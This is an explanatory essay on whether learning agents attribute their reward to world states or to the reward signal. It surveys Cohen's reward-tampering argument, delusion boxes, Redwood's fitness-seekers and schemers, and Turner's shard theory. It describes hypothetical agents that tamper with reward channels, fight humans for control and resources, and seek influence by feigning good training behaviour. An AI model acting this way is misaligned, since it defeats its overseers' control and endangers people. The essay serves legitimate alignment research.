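# Do learning agents favor world-state or signal-based explanations of their reward?

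## Two explanations of the same reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical score of its results. Everything the agent deals with is called the environment. At each step the agent takes an action and gets back an observation, which is what it can see of the environment, and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

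In most real tasks, an agent has to infer from experience the rule that produces its reward. Its designers want some state of the world, such as a tidy room or a cured patient, and arrange for the reward to be high when that state holds. But the reward has to reach the agent by some physical route, such as a sensor, a cable or a person pressing a button. The agent can therefore explain its past rewards in two ways. They may depend on the state of the world that the designers care about (the world-state hypothesis) or on the physical signal that reports that state (the signal hypothesis). Both hypotheses fit the agent's experience as long as the signal is accurate. Researchers disagree about which one a learning agent will favor. This matters in practice because an agent that accepts the signal hypothesis has a reason to tamper with the signal.

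Two more terms recur in the dispute. A world model is an agent's internal model of how its surroundings work and respond to its actions. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the things such a model predicts include observations, states and rewards. A prior is the weight a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing any data.

### The magic box

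*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) illustrates the ambiguity with a hypothetical magic box, which an essay in The Conversation also describes for a general audience. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Assuming such a box sets aside the problem of measuring what people value, so anything that still goes wrong must have another cause.

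The designers want an agent to make the world better, so they point a camera at the box and use a character-recognition program to read the number from the image. The program passes the result to the agent, which treats it as reward. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world as they can the rules of chess, so the agent builds a model by trying actions and watching what happens to the number. After a while, every reward in its history has matched both the number on the box and the number that the camera saw.

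Michael Cohen discussed the example at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He calls the model on which reward equals the number on the box "distal" (far from the agent's own computation) and the model on which reward equals the number the camera records "proximal" (near to it). These are the world-state and signal hypotheses for this case, written μ_dist and μ_prox. Reward might also equal a value further along the channel, such as the number sent down the wire after character recognition or the value in a particular memory cell of the agent's computer. These models are also versions of the signal hypothesis, because each ties reward to a piece of the channel. They all predict the same reward until something disrupts the channel between one stage and the next.

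The usual notation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes reward as a function R(x, u) of the state of the environment, x, and the action, u. The box, the camera and the wire are all parts of the environment, so "reward depends on the state" is true under either explanation. The agent has to find out which part of the state R depends on.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* shows that the same ambiguity arises without magic, using an agent whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button on seeing an apricot. Arbital lists ways the agent could get the reward without supplying an apricot: it could make fakes that fool the observer, get control of the button, change how a press of the button registers in its input, or take over the input channel itself. With a fake apricot, the button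 and the wiring work perfectly, but the observer's belief is wrong. An agent could therefore reasonably consider another explanation, that reward depends on what the observer thinks is on the plate.

Cohen took his two terms from philosophy of mind, where the problem of distal content concerns what mental states are about. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the problem with someone who sees a snake. Why is the resulting mental state about the snake, when a snake-shaped impression on the retina caused it just as reliably and more directly? People clearly do represent the distant object, and a theory of the mind has to explain how. As evidence that they do, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that nobody would walk across a room to sit on a pattern of retinal firings. For a reward-learning agent, the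 question is which of several causes in a chain it will believe its reward depends on.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a learner should move from a prior to a posterior, the weight a hypothesis has after the data. For two rival hypotheses it takes a simple form in terms of odds:

P(signal | data) / P(world state | data) = [P(data | signal) / P(data | world state)] × [P(signal) / P(world state)]

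The left side is the posterior odds, the middle bracket compares how well each hypothesis predicted the data, and the last bracket is the prior odds. In the magic-box case, both hypotheses predicted every reward in the history equally well, so the middle bracket equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Even a million more rewards through an accurate channel would not change them. Bayes' rule does not determine the prior odds either. As *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out, the axioms of probability tell a learner how to compute posteriors from priors but are "mute about how to choose the prior".

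Arbital gives a small formal example showing why the training record is uninformative. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. During training, the designers restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions. Within that range, the variables Eₘ₊₁ to Eₙ, which stand for things like interference with the button, stay at zero, and reward equals E₁. Later the agent's range of action widens and those variables can change. Some of their settings produce reward without an apricot, and with less effort than producing one. The agent's training gave it no evidence about reward in those settings. Arbital expects an agent under ordinary training methods to produce apricots at first and switch to the easier means later, though this is a prediction about a toy problem that Arbital describes as untested.

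The agent can get data that distinguishes the two explanations by, for example, slipping a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box. The setup guarantees this result because the agent's program uses as reward whatever comes through the channel. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim that no observation can refute the hypothesis that what counted was sending the reward. Strictly, this is true only of the hypothesis about the last link in the channel. An engineer who swapped the cable could refute the version about the camera, but a version about the wire or the memory cell would replace it.

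### Simplicity as a prior

One well-known proposal gives simpler hypotheses more weight and measures simplicity by description length. The description length of a hypothesis, K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it in a given programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) assigns each hypothesis the prior weight 2^(−K). This follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits, because every computable hypothesis gets some weight, and Occam's razor, because longer hypotheses get less.

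The powers of two have a natural interpretation as coin-flip probabilities, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's definition of the prior, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it. If a fair coin flip determines each bit of a program, any particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its probability.

The prior odds between the two explanations then depend only on the difference in their lengths. Suppose the signal hypothesis takes 20 more bits to state, because the program has to pick out the camera from everything else in the world. The prior odds favor the world-state hypothesis by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to 1. If the world-state hypothesis is 20 bits longer instead, the odds favor the signal hypothesis by the same ratio. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text, so a very small difference in length makes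 the prior very lopsided.

But a little contrary evidence would erase a lead of that size. Suppose the world-state hypothesis allows for a stray reward once in a thousand steps. Each time the agent learns from another source that the camera misread the box, and finds that its reward followed the camera, the odds shift toward the signal hypothesis by a factor of about a thousand, or ten bits, so two such cases would be enough to erase the lead.

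A more serious difficulty is that K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of any hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but that amount can easily exceed 20 bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the resulting prior "completely objective". That is defensible when enough data can arrive to outweigh the constant, but here the data do not distinguish between the two explanations, so the constant continues to matter. An agent whose internal language has a short expression for "what the camera sees" and an agent whose language has a short expression for "how good the world is" would start with opposite leanings and keep them. The abstract formula does not specify which language a real agent has, or whether the extra bits encode a description of the camera or a bridge rule,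 which links states of the modeled world to the agent's inputs.

### Agents that hold hypotheses and agents that may not

The agent discussed so far has explicit hypotheses about its reward. Researchers call such an agent model-based because it predicts reward with a model and uses the prediction to plan. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as having a probability distribution over all computable environments and picking actions with high expected reward under that distribution. This distribution is literally a prior, and it assigns a probability to each of the two hypotheses.

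Many practical systems are policy learners, which means that training adjusts their behavior directly according to the reward, by trial and error, without requiring a model of where the reward comes from. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that such "model-free" algorithms contain no explicit world model, although researchers have reported something like internal maps in the networks of navigation agents trained this way. So a trained network may contain a model even if its design does not include one.

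For a policy learner, "prior" has to be used more loosely, to mean the inductive bias of training, which comes from the network's architecture, its initial settings, any earlier training and the optimization method. A policy that pursues the world state and a policy that pursues the signal can behave identically throughout training and earn the same rewards. The counterpart of the prior odds is how much more readily training produces one than the other. Whether this bias is related to program length is an empirical question, so the formula 2^(−K) cannot simply be carried over.

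Cohen expects the distinction to matter less as systems improve. In the Hear This Idea interview, he argues that a policy that does well across many unfamiliar tasks has to work out what earns reward in each one during the task, so its computation must include something like hypothesis testing, even if nobody designed it to. He grants that a policy can do without this on narrow tasks.

### What the agent does differently

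As long as the agent cannot tamper with the reward channel, it ranks its actions the same way under both hypotheses, so it improves the world whichever one it believes. The rankings differ when an available action would stop the signal from reflecting the state of the world, such as holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera.

Whether the agent cheats depends on the prior probability it gives each hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work keeps the box at 0.6, and that the box falls to 0.5 if the agent holds the card instead of working. On the world-state hypothesis, the agent earns 0.6 per step by working and 0.5 by holding the card. On the signal hypothesis, it earns 0.6 by working and 1 by holding the card. An agent that gives the signal hypothesis a probability of p expects 0.5 + 0.5p from the card, so it prefers the card once p exceeds 0.2. It therefore cheats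 if it considers the two hypotheses equally likely, but keeps working if it puts the odds against the signal hypothesis at a million to one.

An older thought experiment covers the case where p is 1. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. A reinforcement learner gets a constant reward of 1 with the device and an average below 1 without it, so Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the device. (*Model-based Utility Functions* objects that their arguments, though formally written, are not complete proofs.) In reaching this conclusion, Ring and Orseau assume the signal hypothesis, which is that the reward that counts is the one that arrives after the alteration.

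Cohen thinks the consequences would be extreme if the agent were very capable. An agent that believed the signal hypothesis could always do more to keep the camera reading 1, because humans or an asteroid might interfere. The essay in The Conversation concludes that this agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. In the magic-box case, an agent convinced of the world-state hypothesis would try to make the world as good as possible. Cohen adds that even this agent might seek power to make sure that things go well.

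The prior also affects whether the agent ever learns which hypothesis is true. In the example above, holding up the card for one step loses 0.1 of reward if the world-state hypothesis is true, and reveals a way to gain 0.4 on every later step if the signal hypothesis is true. At odds of 2^20 to 1 against the signal hypothesis, the test is worthwhile for an agent that expects more than about 262,000 further steps, values reward on all of them equally and fears no punishment for trying. At one decision a second, that is three days. If the difference is 40 bits instead of 20, the time is about 8,700 years. Cohen's argument holds only if the agent runs the test, so it depends on the assumption that the agent has no enormous inductive bias toward the world-state hypothesis.

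## The case that the signal hypothesis is simple enough to take seriously

People who expect a capable agent to pursue its reward signal may be making one of two claims about its prior. The strong claim is that the signal hypothesis is simpler than the world-state hypothesis, so an agent that prefers simple explanations believes it from the start. The weak claim is that the agent has no large bias against the signal hypothesis, whichever hypothesis is simpler.

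Cohen's argument requires only the weak claim, which is Assumption 3 of the six he discusses in the Hear This Idea interview. He also assumes that an advanced agent thinks up explanations of its reward at least as well as a person would, plans rationally under uncertainty, and can test one explanation against the other without giving up much. Such an agent will run the test even if it thinks the signal hypothesis is probably false, and the result then refutes the world-state hypothesis. The remaining two assumptions are about whether an agent could seize control of the channel and defeat the people trying to stop it. Cohen and colleagues are similarly cautious in one version of their abstract, where they write that an agent "may hypothesize" that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers.

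Cohen rejects an extreme form of the strong claim, in which a reinforcement learner would consider only μ_prox. He thinks earlier writers on AI risk took this for granted, and he agrees with critics who find it unlikely. But he disagrees when those critics go from saying that the agent will probably consider μ_dist to saying that it will consider nothing else.

### Counting only the bits that differ

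A complete hypothesis about reward has two parts: a world model, W, and a rule that assigns a reward to each state of the modeled world. If both hypotheses use the same W, its length cancels out when the agent compares them:

K(μ_prox) − K(μ_dist) ≈ K(signal rule | W) − K(world-state rule | W)

K(rule | W) is the number of bits needed to state the rule for an agent that already has W. A realistic W would be enormous, but only the two short rules affect the odds. In the magic-box case, the rules are "the number on that box" and "the number that camera reads". They have the same form, so neither is likely to be much longer than the other.

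The comparison is harder when the designers care about something harder to define than a number on a box. Cohen also discusses a person who types how satisfied they are into a computer. The signal rule is then "the number typed on that keyboard" and the world-state rule is "how satisfied this person is". Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the signal rule takes 60 bits and picking out the person takes 40. If W already contains a variable for each person's satisfaction, pointing to it might take another 10 bits, so the world-state rule takes 50 bits and starts out favored by 2^10, or about a thousand to 1. But if W represents people only as bodies that move and make sounds, the agent has to construct a definition of satisfaction, which might take 200 bits. The world-state rule then takes 240 bits, and the signal hypothesis starts out favored by 2^180, or about 10^54 to 1.

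The strong claim depends on what the world model already contains. An agent that built its model from human writing probably has a ready-made concept of satisfaction, while one that built it from video and motor commands may not. Nobody has measured these description lengths for a real system, so the intuition that a keystroke must be simpler than a mental state is only as reliable as one's guess about which concepts the agent has.

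The subtraction also assumes that the world model and the reward rule are separate parts. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, treat their agent's learned model as a black box, because it need not contain any representation of the world's state that a person would recognize. Such a model may not divide into those two parts. Program length also isn't the only possible measure of simplicity. The agent's prior in that paper limits how much information a model may store.

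### Why chess is an exception

Cohen concedes that Assumption 3 fails for some agents, such as a program that has only ever seen chess boards and only ever played chess. Its world-state hypothesis is that the world is a chess board and reward comes from winning. Its signal hypothesis is that the world is Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and reward comes from the memory cell that records who won. The two hypotheses no longer share a world model, so W doesn't cancel. If the rules of chess take a thousand bits and a usable model of Earth takes ten million (again, invented figures), the signal hypothesis needs almost ten million more bits than the world-state hypothesis.

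In the interview, Cohen says that a rational agent in this situation would take the world-state hypothesis as given and spend no time on the question. It would also struggle to run a test, because its only actions are chess moves. It would have to do something like use its pawn moves to send messages to the people watching.

Cohen thinks the exception doesn't apply to agents that do useful work in the real world. An agent whose tasks require it to understand computers, cameras and other infrastructure needs a detailed world model W in any case. Once it has that model, the signal hypothesis adds only the few extra bits of its reward rule. He also expects developers to build a pretrained world model into many agents, which would put cameras and computers in W before the agent received its first reward.

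One objection is that developers could keep putting agents in small artificial worlds. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, produce results that matter outside their narrow domains. Cohen replies that a person had to notice that each of these small, well-defined problems was worth solving. A very advanced agent could find such problems better than its designers, so designers with real-world goals would have little reason to confine it to one. This forecast about incentives could be wrong if narrow systems are cheaper or easier to trust. Even then, an agent working in the real world would need a model of it.

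That point removes the added complexity of modeling Earth, but the agent still has to pick out one particular camera or memory cell from everything in its model, which adds some complexity back. An agent can know how cameras work without knowing which one feeds its reward. How much complexity this adds depends on the job. An agent that writes software and runs the tests that decide its score works with the signal regularly, so the signal hypothesis should add very little. For a warehouse robot whose score comes from an office it has never modeled, the hypothesis could add much more.

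### How large is a large bias?

How many bits make a bias "large" in the sense of Assumption 3 depends on what the agent could gain by checking and what it would have to give up to check. A rational agent ignores a hypothesis only if p × G < c, where p is the probability it gives the hypothesis, G is what it would gain by finding out that the hypothesis is true, and c is the reward it would give up to check. Cohen's example in the interview is an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, G is at most 5, so the agent should give up at most five billionths of a reward to find out, which in practice means it shouldn't check. As with the card held up to the camera, this conclusion reverses if the agent cares about a longer future. With the same prior, an agent that cares about its next ten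 billion rewards should be willing to give up as many as ten of them to find out.

The inequality applies to agents that weigh all their hypotheses when they plan, and not every design does. The 2021 paper describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which usually plans with only the most probable world model and ignores the rest. If μ_dist were only slightly ahead, BoMAI would act as though μ_dist were certain. When BoMAI explores, a human mentor chooses its actions, and a mentor would presumably not hold a card in front of the camera. So even a bias of one bit could keep such an agent from ever testing the signal hypothesis. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that weigh their uncertainty, but he cautions in the interview that this is not a given, since he has designed one that doesn't.

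### The argument from dogmatism

Cohen's other argument for Assumption 3 is about competence in general. Dismissing a hypothesis that a person would find reasonable, without evidence against it, is more or less what people mean by dogmatism, and dogmatism has a poor record. An agent that dismissed μ_prox this way would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, and would perform worse across its work as a result. Cohen therefore expects very advanced agents to be open-minded enough to consider μ_prox.

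In the interview, Cohen applies the same reasoning to a video game in which the goal is to reach a star that has always appeared on the right side of the screen. An agent that has become certain the goal is to go right will do badly when the star moves to the left. A better agent would try whichever explanation seems most plausible and change its behavior based on the result. He concludes that an agent will be less capable if it becomes certain about hypotheses that its past experience could not distinguish.

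The argument is persuasive about open-mindedness in general. Any agent that works with instruments needs to be able to separate a reading from the thing it measures. A warehouse robot, for example, needs to tell a jammed scale from a heavy box. An agent with that ability already has the concepts needed to form the signal hypothesis.

The argument is weaker as a reason to expect the agent to apply those ideas to its own reward. In the star example, the dogmatic agent loses reward that its designers want it to earn, so further training would correct the mistake. An agent that never considers the signal hypothesis loses only the reward it could have got by tampering. As long as the signal stays accurate in training, that loss is zero, and nothing in training pushes the agent to become more open-minded on this subject. Cohen would have to answer that such a narrow blind spot is improbable and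 that a bias of this kind would spread. But people have narrow blind spots fairly often. Plenty of good scientists hold some conviction that no evidence would shift, and do excellent work on everything else.

Cohen's argument is stronger if the reward signal has faults that the agent can exploit during training. Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that passes some wrong programs. An agent that considers the possibility that reward depends on passing the test will earn more on that task than an agent convinced that reward depends on the program being correct. Training then directly penalizes agents that ignore this possibility, a selection pressure that is otherwise missing from Cohen's argument.

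### Cohen's estimates

Cohen has estimated how likely Assumption 3 is to fail in a future where at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid his assumptions. He gives a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of those agents, a 10% chance for at least 75%, and a 3% chance for at least 90%.

Cohen deliberately made these figures optimistic. He chose numbers he would be willing to defend against someone more hopeful than he is, and he warns readers not to assume they are close to his real opinion. Even so, they imply at least a 75% chance that the assumption holds for more than 65% of the agents, and at least a 97% chance that it holds for more than 10%. The second figure matters more to his conclusion because he thinks a single agent that meets all six assumptions could be enough for a catastrophe. His estimate of the chance that every one of these agents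 breaks at least one of the six, also optimistic, is 10%.

The estimates are judgments without supporting data. Cohen's example of failure is the chess player, so the figures seem to be largely a forecast of how many advanced agents will work in small closed worlds. Someone who thinks training can give an agent a strong bias toward the world-state hypothesis even in the real world would have reason to choose much higher numbers.

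### Idealized agents that take their input as the goal

Support for the strong claim seems to come from theoretical work on agents whose goal is a function of what they observe. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau model several agents closely on AIXI. Each agent's utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 to any history of actions and observations. For the reinforcement-learning agent, each observation contains a reward and some other information, and the value of a history is its latest reward. AIXI is the version of this agent that uses the description-length prior.

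The delusion box sits between the agent and an inner environment. Each action the agent takes combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a small program for the box. The box runs that program on the inner environment's output and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output a reward of 1 forever.

Ring and Orseau work out when the agent will do so. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. By using the box it expects at least P. By not using it, it expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which allows for a perfect reward in case there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

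P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For an agent that averages 0.6 by honest work, the threshold is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires.

P is only the probability that the box exists. The setup assumes that a forged reward counts, so the strong claim is true by construction, and the calculation uses no prior over the two hypotheses about reward.

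The same thing happens to agents that have no reward. One of Ring and Orseau's agents seeks a goal, defined as a certain pattern in its observations, and uses the box to forge that pattern whenever this is quicker than actually reaching the goal. Another tries to predict its next input, and sets the box to produce something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since forged observations would teach it nothing about the environment. The problem therefore arises from defining success in terms of inputs, of which reward is one example. Unlike the goal-seeking and prediction agents, the reinforcement learner needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the world as it is. In a variant where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reinforcement learner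 behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve that code.

An agent can have its input as its goal and still be wrong about what controls that input. AIXI always tries to maximize the reward it receives. If its best model wrongly predicted that a card in front of the camera would make no difference, AIXI would keep working to raise the number on the box. Ring and Orseau skip this stage by assuming that the agent has already learned about the delusion box, whereas Assumption 3 is about whether the agent would ever look for it.

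In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues address how AIXI would come to believe the signal hypothesis. One of AIXI's many hypotheses is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer", and they expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually because it is true. This argument relies on evidence and doesn't require the hypothesis to be simple. It does require some event, such as a slip of the operator's finger, in which the key pressed doesn't match what it is meant to report. The theory of idealized agents supports the weak claim fairly well, because AIXI gives every computable hypothesis some weight and plans with all of them, but it doesn't establish that the signal hypothesis is the shorter one.

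### One goal for every task

A trained neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses, so the case for the signal hypothesis has to be made another way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares three common predictions about powerful AI systems: that they will pursue reward, that they will have a mixture of habits suited to particular contexts, or that they will have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for all three is that an AI with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors, called "fit" behavior. As with the magic box, all the candidates are consistent with success in training, so choosing between them requires something like a prior.

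*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests why that prior might favor a "fitness-seeker", an AI that pursues reward or something closely connected with how training selects among behaviors. Such an AI has a single goal that applies in every context. Training may favor this kind of goal because a pattern of thought that is useful everywhere gets reinforced everywhere, or because of a more general pressure toward simplicity. The alternative is a collection of narrower motivations that together produce equally fit behavior, which Redwood calls a kludge.

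Suppose, using invented numbers, that training covers a thousand kinds of task and that specifying a separate goal for each takes 30 bits. The full collection takes 30,000 bits, and the network has to learn each goal from its training on that task alone. A single goal such as "find out what earns reward here and do it" might take 100 bits, and every task helps to reinforce it.

A reward-seeker's simpler goal requires more reasoning, because it has to work out what each task rewards, while an AI with the right narrow goal can start the task directly. If Cohen is right about unfamiliar tasks, a capable agent has to work this out anyway. The advantage also depends on whether what the network learns on one task carries over to others. If it doesn't, a narrow goal may develop faster on its own task than a general one.

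A bigger weakness is that a thousand separate goals may be the wrong alternative to compare with reward-seeking. "Do what the user intends" is also a single goal that applies to every task, and it is a version of the world-state hypothesis. If rewards always matched users' intentions, this goal would earn as much reward as reward-seeking and benefit as much from being general. Reward-seeking earns more only on tasks where the score and the intention differ. Redwood acknowledges that developers can reduce this advantage. One method is inoculation prompting, in which training prompts tell the AI to exploit flaws in the scoring, so that an AI that does what people ask also scores well. Partly for this reason, Redwood considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

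The simplicity argument is stronger against one rival, the schemer. In Redwood's sense, a schemer is an AI that performs well in training because it wants influence later for some long-term purpose. It also has a single goal for all contexts, but it needs extra reasoning to get from that goal to good performance, including a way to recognize when another strategy would serve the goal better and switch to it. Training never uses that part of the reasoning, so it might gradually disappear and leave an AI that seeks fitness for its own sake.

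Redwood's main qualification is that reward is only one of several targets that are about equally simple. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. A return-on-the-action seeker cares about the return on its current action alone, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor. Language-model training commonly gives a single reward at the end of an episode. Each action's return then equals the reward for the whole episode, so the two kinds of AI behave identically. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the AI that does the work after training, and will give up reward to get there.

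Redwood describes an "honest test" that could separate some of these. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its training process inside an isolated container. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum if it believes the offer. An influence-seeker should decline, because developers who saw it take the reward might not deploy it.

If there were eight equally simple targets, each would start with an eighth of the family's total weight, a loss of only three bits. Having several such targets therefore lowers the chance that an AI's goal is reward, but does little to lower the chance that it ends up with some goal in the family. An influence-seeker fits neither hypothesis about reward, since it would sacrifice both the task and the signal to stay in use.

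Redwood Research also argues that the concept of reward applies poorly to many situations, including ordinary use after training, where there may be no reward at all. It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do there, though it might act as if it were still in training. If it needed an extra rule for these cases, reward would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive as a goal. But every training task has a reward, so this added complexity would not count against reward-seeking while the AI's goals were forming.

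## The case that learned values attach to features of the world

The simplicity argument compares finished goals and leaves out how a network arrives at one. Networks learn gradually, and what they have already learned affects what they learn next. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued from this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his website, TurnTrout. He concluded that a trained agent would mainly come to care about things in the world that had accompanied its reward, such as a coin in a video game or a finished task, rather than the reward itself.

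### The argument from order of learning

Turner's argument is about policy learners. It rests on the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The easiest computations to strengthen are ones the network already performs. His example is a robot that puts trash in a trash can while a person presses a button to deliver its reward. The robot needs to detect trash to do the job, but at first it doesn't need to represent the button or the reward. Each press therefore strengthens rules like "if there is trash in view, grab it".

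The robot may later work out that the button causes its reward. By then, its decisions depend on computations about trash, which give it no reason to press the button. Turner adds that a robot smart enough to understand its own training would see that pressing the button would change what it cares about, so less trash would get put away. It would therefore leave the button alone. This robot could be certain that the signal hypothesis is true and still not act on it. Cohen's argument about testing hypotheses doesn't cover this possibility.

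A robot that happened to press the button early in training would get rewarded for it and would press it more. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. He also expects agents to develop some weaker interest in reward once they understand their training.

One objection is that a robot might think "putting trash away will lead to reward" from the beginning, so that training strengthens that thought instead. In 2022, Turner replied by asking why a robot in a blue room wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". Many things accompany success, and he saw no reason for an untrained network to pick out reward from among them. His reply works only if the network is no more likely to think about reward than about walls.

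### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Experiments on animals show a similar effect. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock. He then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. These rats learned very little fear of the light, while rats that had only ever experienced the noise and light together did come to fear it. What the first rats already knew about the noise had blocked them from learning about the light.

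Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that explains blocking:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is how strongly the animal associates cue i with the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is how much that changes in one trial. αᵢ depends on how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The prediction error is λ − ΣV, and the same error is used to update every cue present. Once one cue predicts the outcome, the error is close to zero, so the animal learns almost nothing about a new cue presented with it.

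Suppose we apply the rule to the trash robot, with λ = 1 and αᵢβ = 0.3 for every cue. At first the robot sees trash go into the can and gets a reward, but it can't see the button. The strength of the trash cue rises from 0 to 0.3 on the first trial, to 0.51 on the second and to about 0.97 after ten. The person then moves the button into view and presses it there on every rewarded trial. The two cues share the remaining error of about 0.028 equally, so the button's strength never gets above about 0.014. If both cues had been visible from the start, each would have approached 0.5.

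The trash cue blocks the button less when its head start is shorter. The button's strength would reach about 0.084 after a five-trial head start and 0.245 after a two-trial one. Making the button more noticeable doesn't help much. Even if it were three times as noticeable as the trash, its strength would reach only 0.021 after a ten-trial head start.

A Bayesian learner reaches the same beliefs regardless of the order in which it sees the evidence. Order does matter for a learner that follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so its early trials partly serve as a prior. Turner could therefore expect the learner to favor the world-state explanation without claiming that the world state has the shorter description.

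But blocking lasts only while the trash cue predicts reward. Suppose the person presses the button by mistake when the robot has put nothing away. The error on that trial is 0.986, and the button's strength jumps from 0.014 to about 0.31. If such mistakes continue, and the person sometimes forgets to press the button when trash does go in the can, the strengths move toward 1 for the button and 0 for the trash, because only those values predict every trial correctly. Learning the trash cue first therefore keeps value attached to the world state only as long as the signal is accurate. Turner expects occasional mistakes to do little harm, since they would weakly strengthen whatever the agent happened to be doing at the time. That seems right for an agent with no concept of the button, since it can't attribute the reward to the button, but it is much less clear for an agent that has noticed it.

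### How far the analogy holds for deep networks

Deep networks can show something like blocking. The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of rarer ones. In its example with pictures of cats and dogs, light intensity distinguished the animals far more often than details such as whiskers did, and the network failed to learn the details.

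To study the mechanism more closely, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network learned to use only the horizontal position. Training it longer didn't change this, nor did several standard regularization methods or a different optimizer.

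The reason is similar to the bracketed term in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the push an example gives to training is 1/(1 + e^m), where m measures how confidently the network gets that example right. An example the network is unsure about has m = 0 and gives a push of 0.5. Once some feature has raised m to 4, the push is only 0.018, about 28 times smaller, so the example does very little to train any feature the network hasn't learned by then.

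Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that making the stronger of two features even stronger reduces a network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes that the learning of the two features is slightly coupled and that the network is so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

This result supports Turner less than it may seem to, because it is about the strength of features, not which one the network learned first. The loss in the theorem penalizes large weights, and for a linear model such a loss has a single optimum. Training that reaches this optimum ends with the same weights regardless of the order in which the model learned the features. Given enough time, the same penalty would undo the blocking in the robot example. Two strengths of 0.5 predict reward as well as strengths of 1 and 0, but the sum of their squares is half as large, so the penalty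 would gradually shift strength from the trash to the button. Early learning may have more lasting effects in deep networks, which aren't linear, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Gradient starvation can favor a feature that designers don't want. Pezeshki and colleagues open with the example of Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic but was responding to small unconscious movements by his trainer. The movements were easier to learn than arithmetic, and once responding to them earned him rewards, he had no need to learn arithmetic. Early learning can therefore attach an agent to the world state or to something about its evaluator, depending on which is easier to detect.

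### Turner's diamond story and Soares's objection

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), also on TurnTrout, applies the argument to a complete plan for training an AI to make a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid having to define human values, and the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone at the end. He presents the story as a template with invented details. It uses the vocabulary of shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. A shard is an influence on decisions that was created by past reinforcement and is activated in certain situations.

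The AI starts as a network pretrained on data containing more diamonds than usual, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot body by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds. To stop it from learning to approach shiny things in general, they replace the diamond with a sapphire, chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize it for approaching those. Turner expects the simplest change that fits all these cases to be a rule like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". He also thinks the AI can't fake its behavior at this stage, because it doesn't yet know it is in training.

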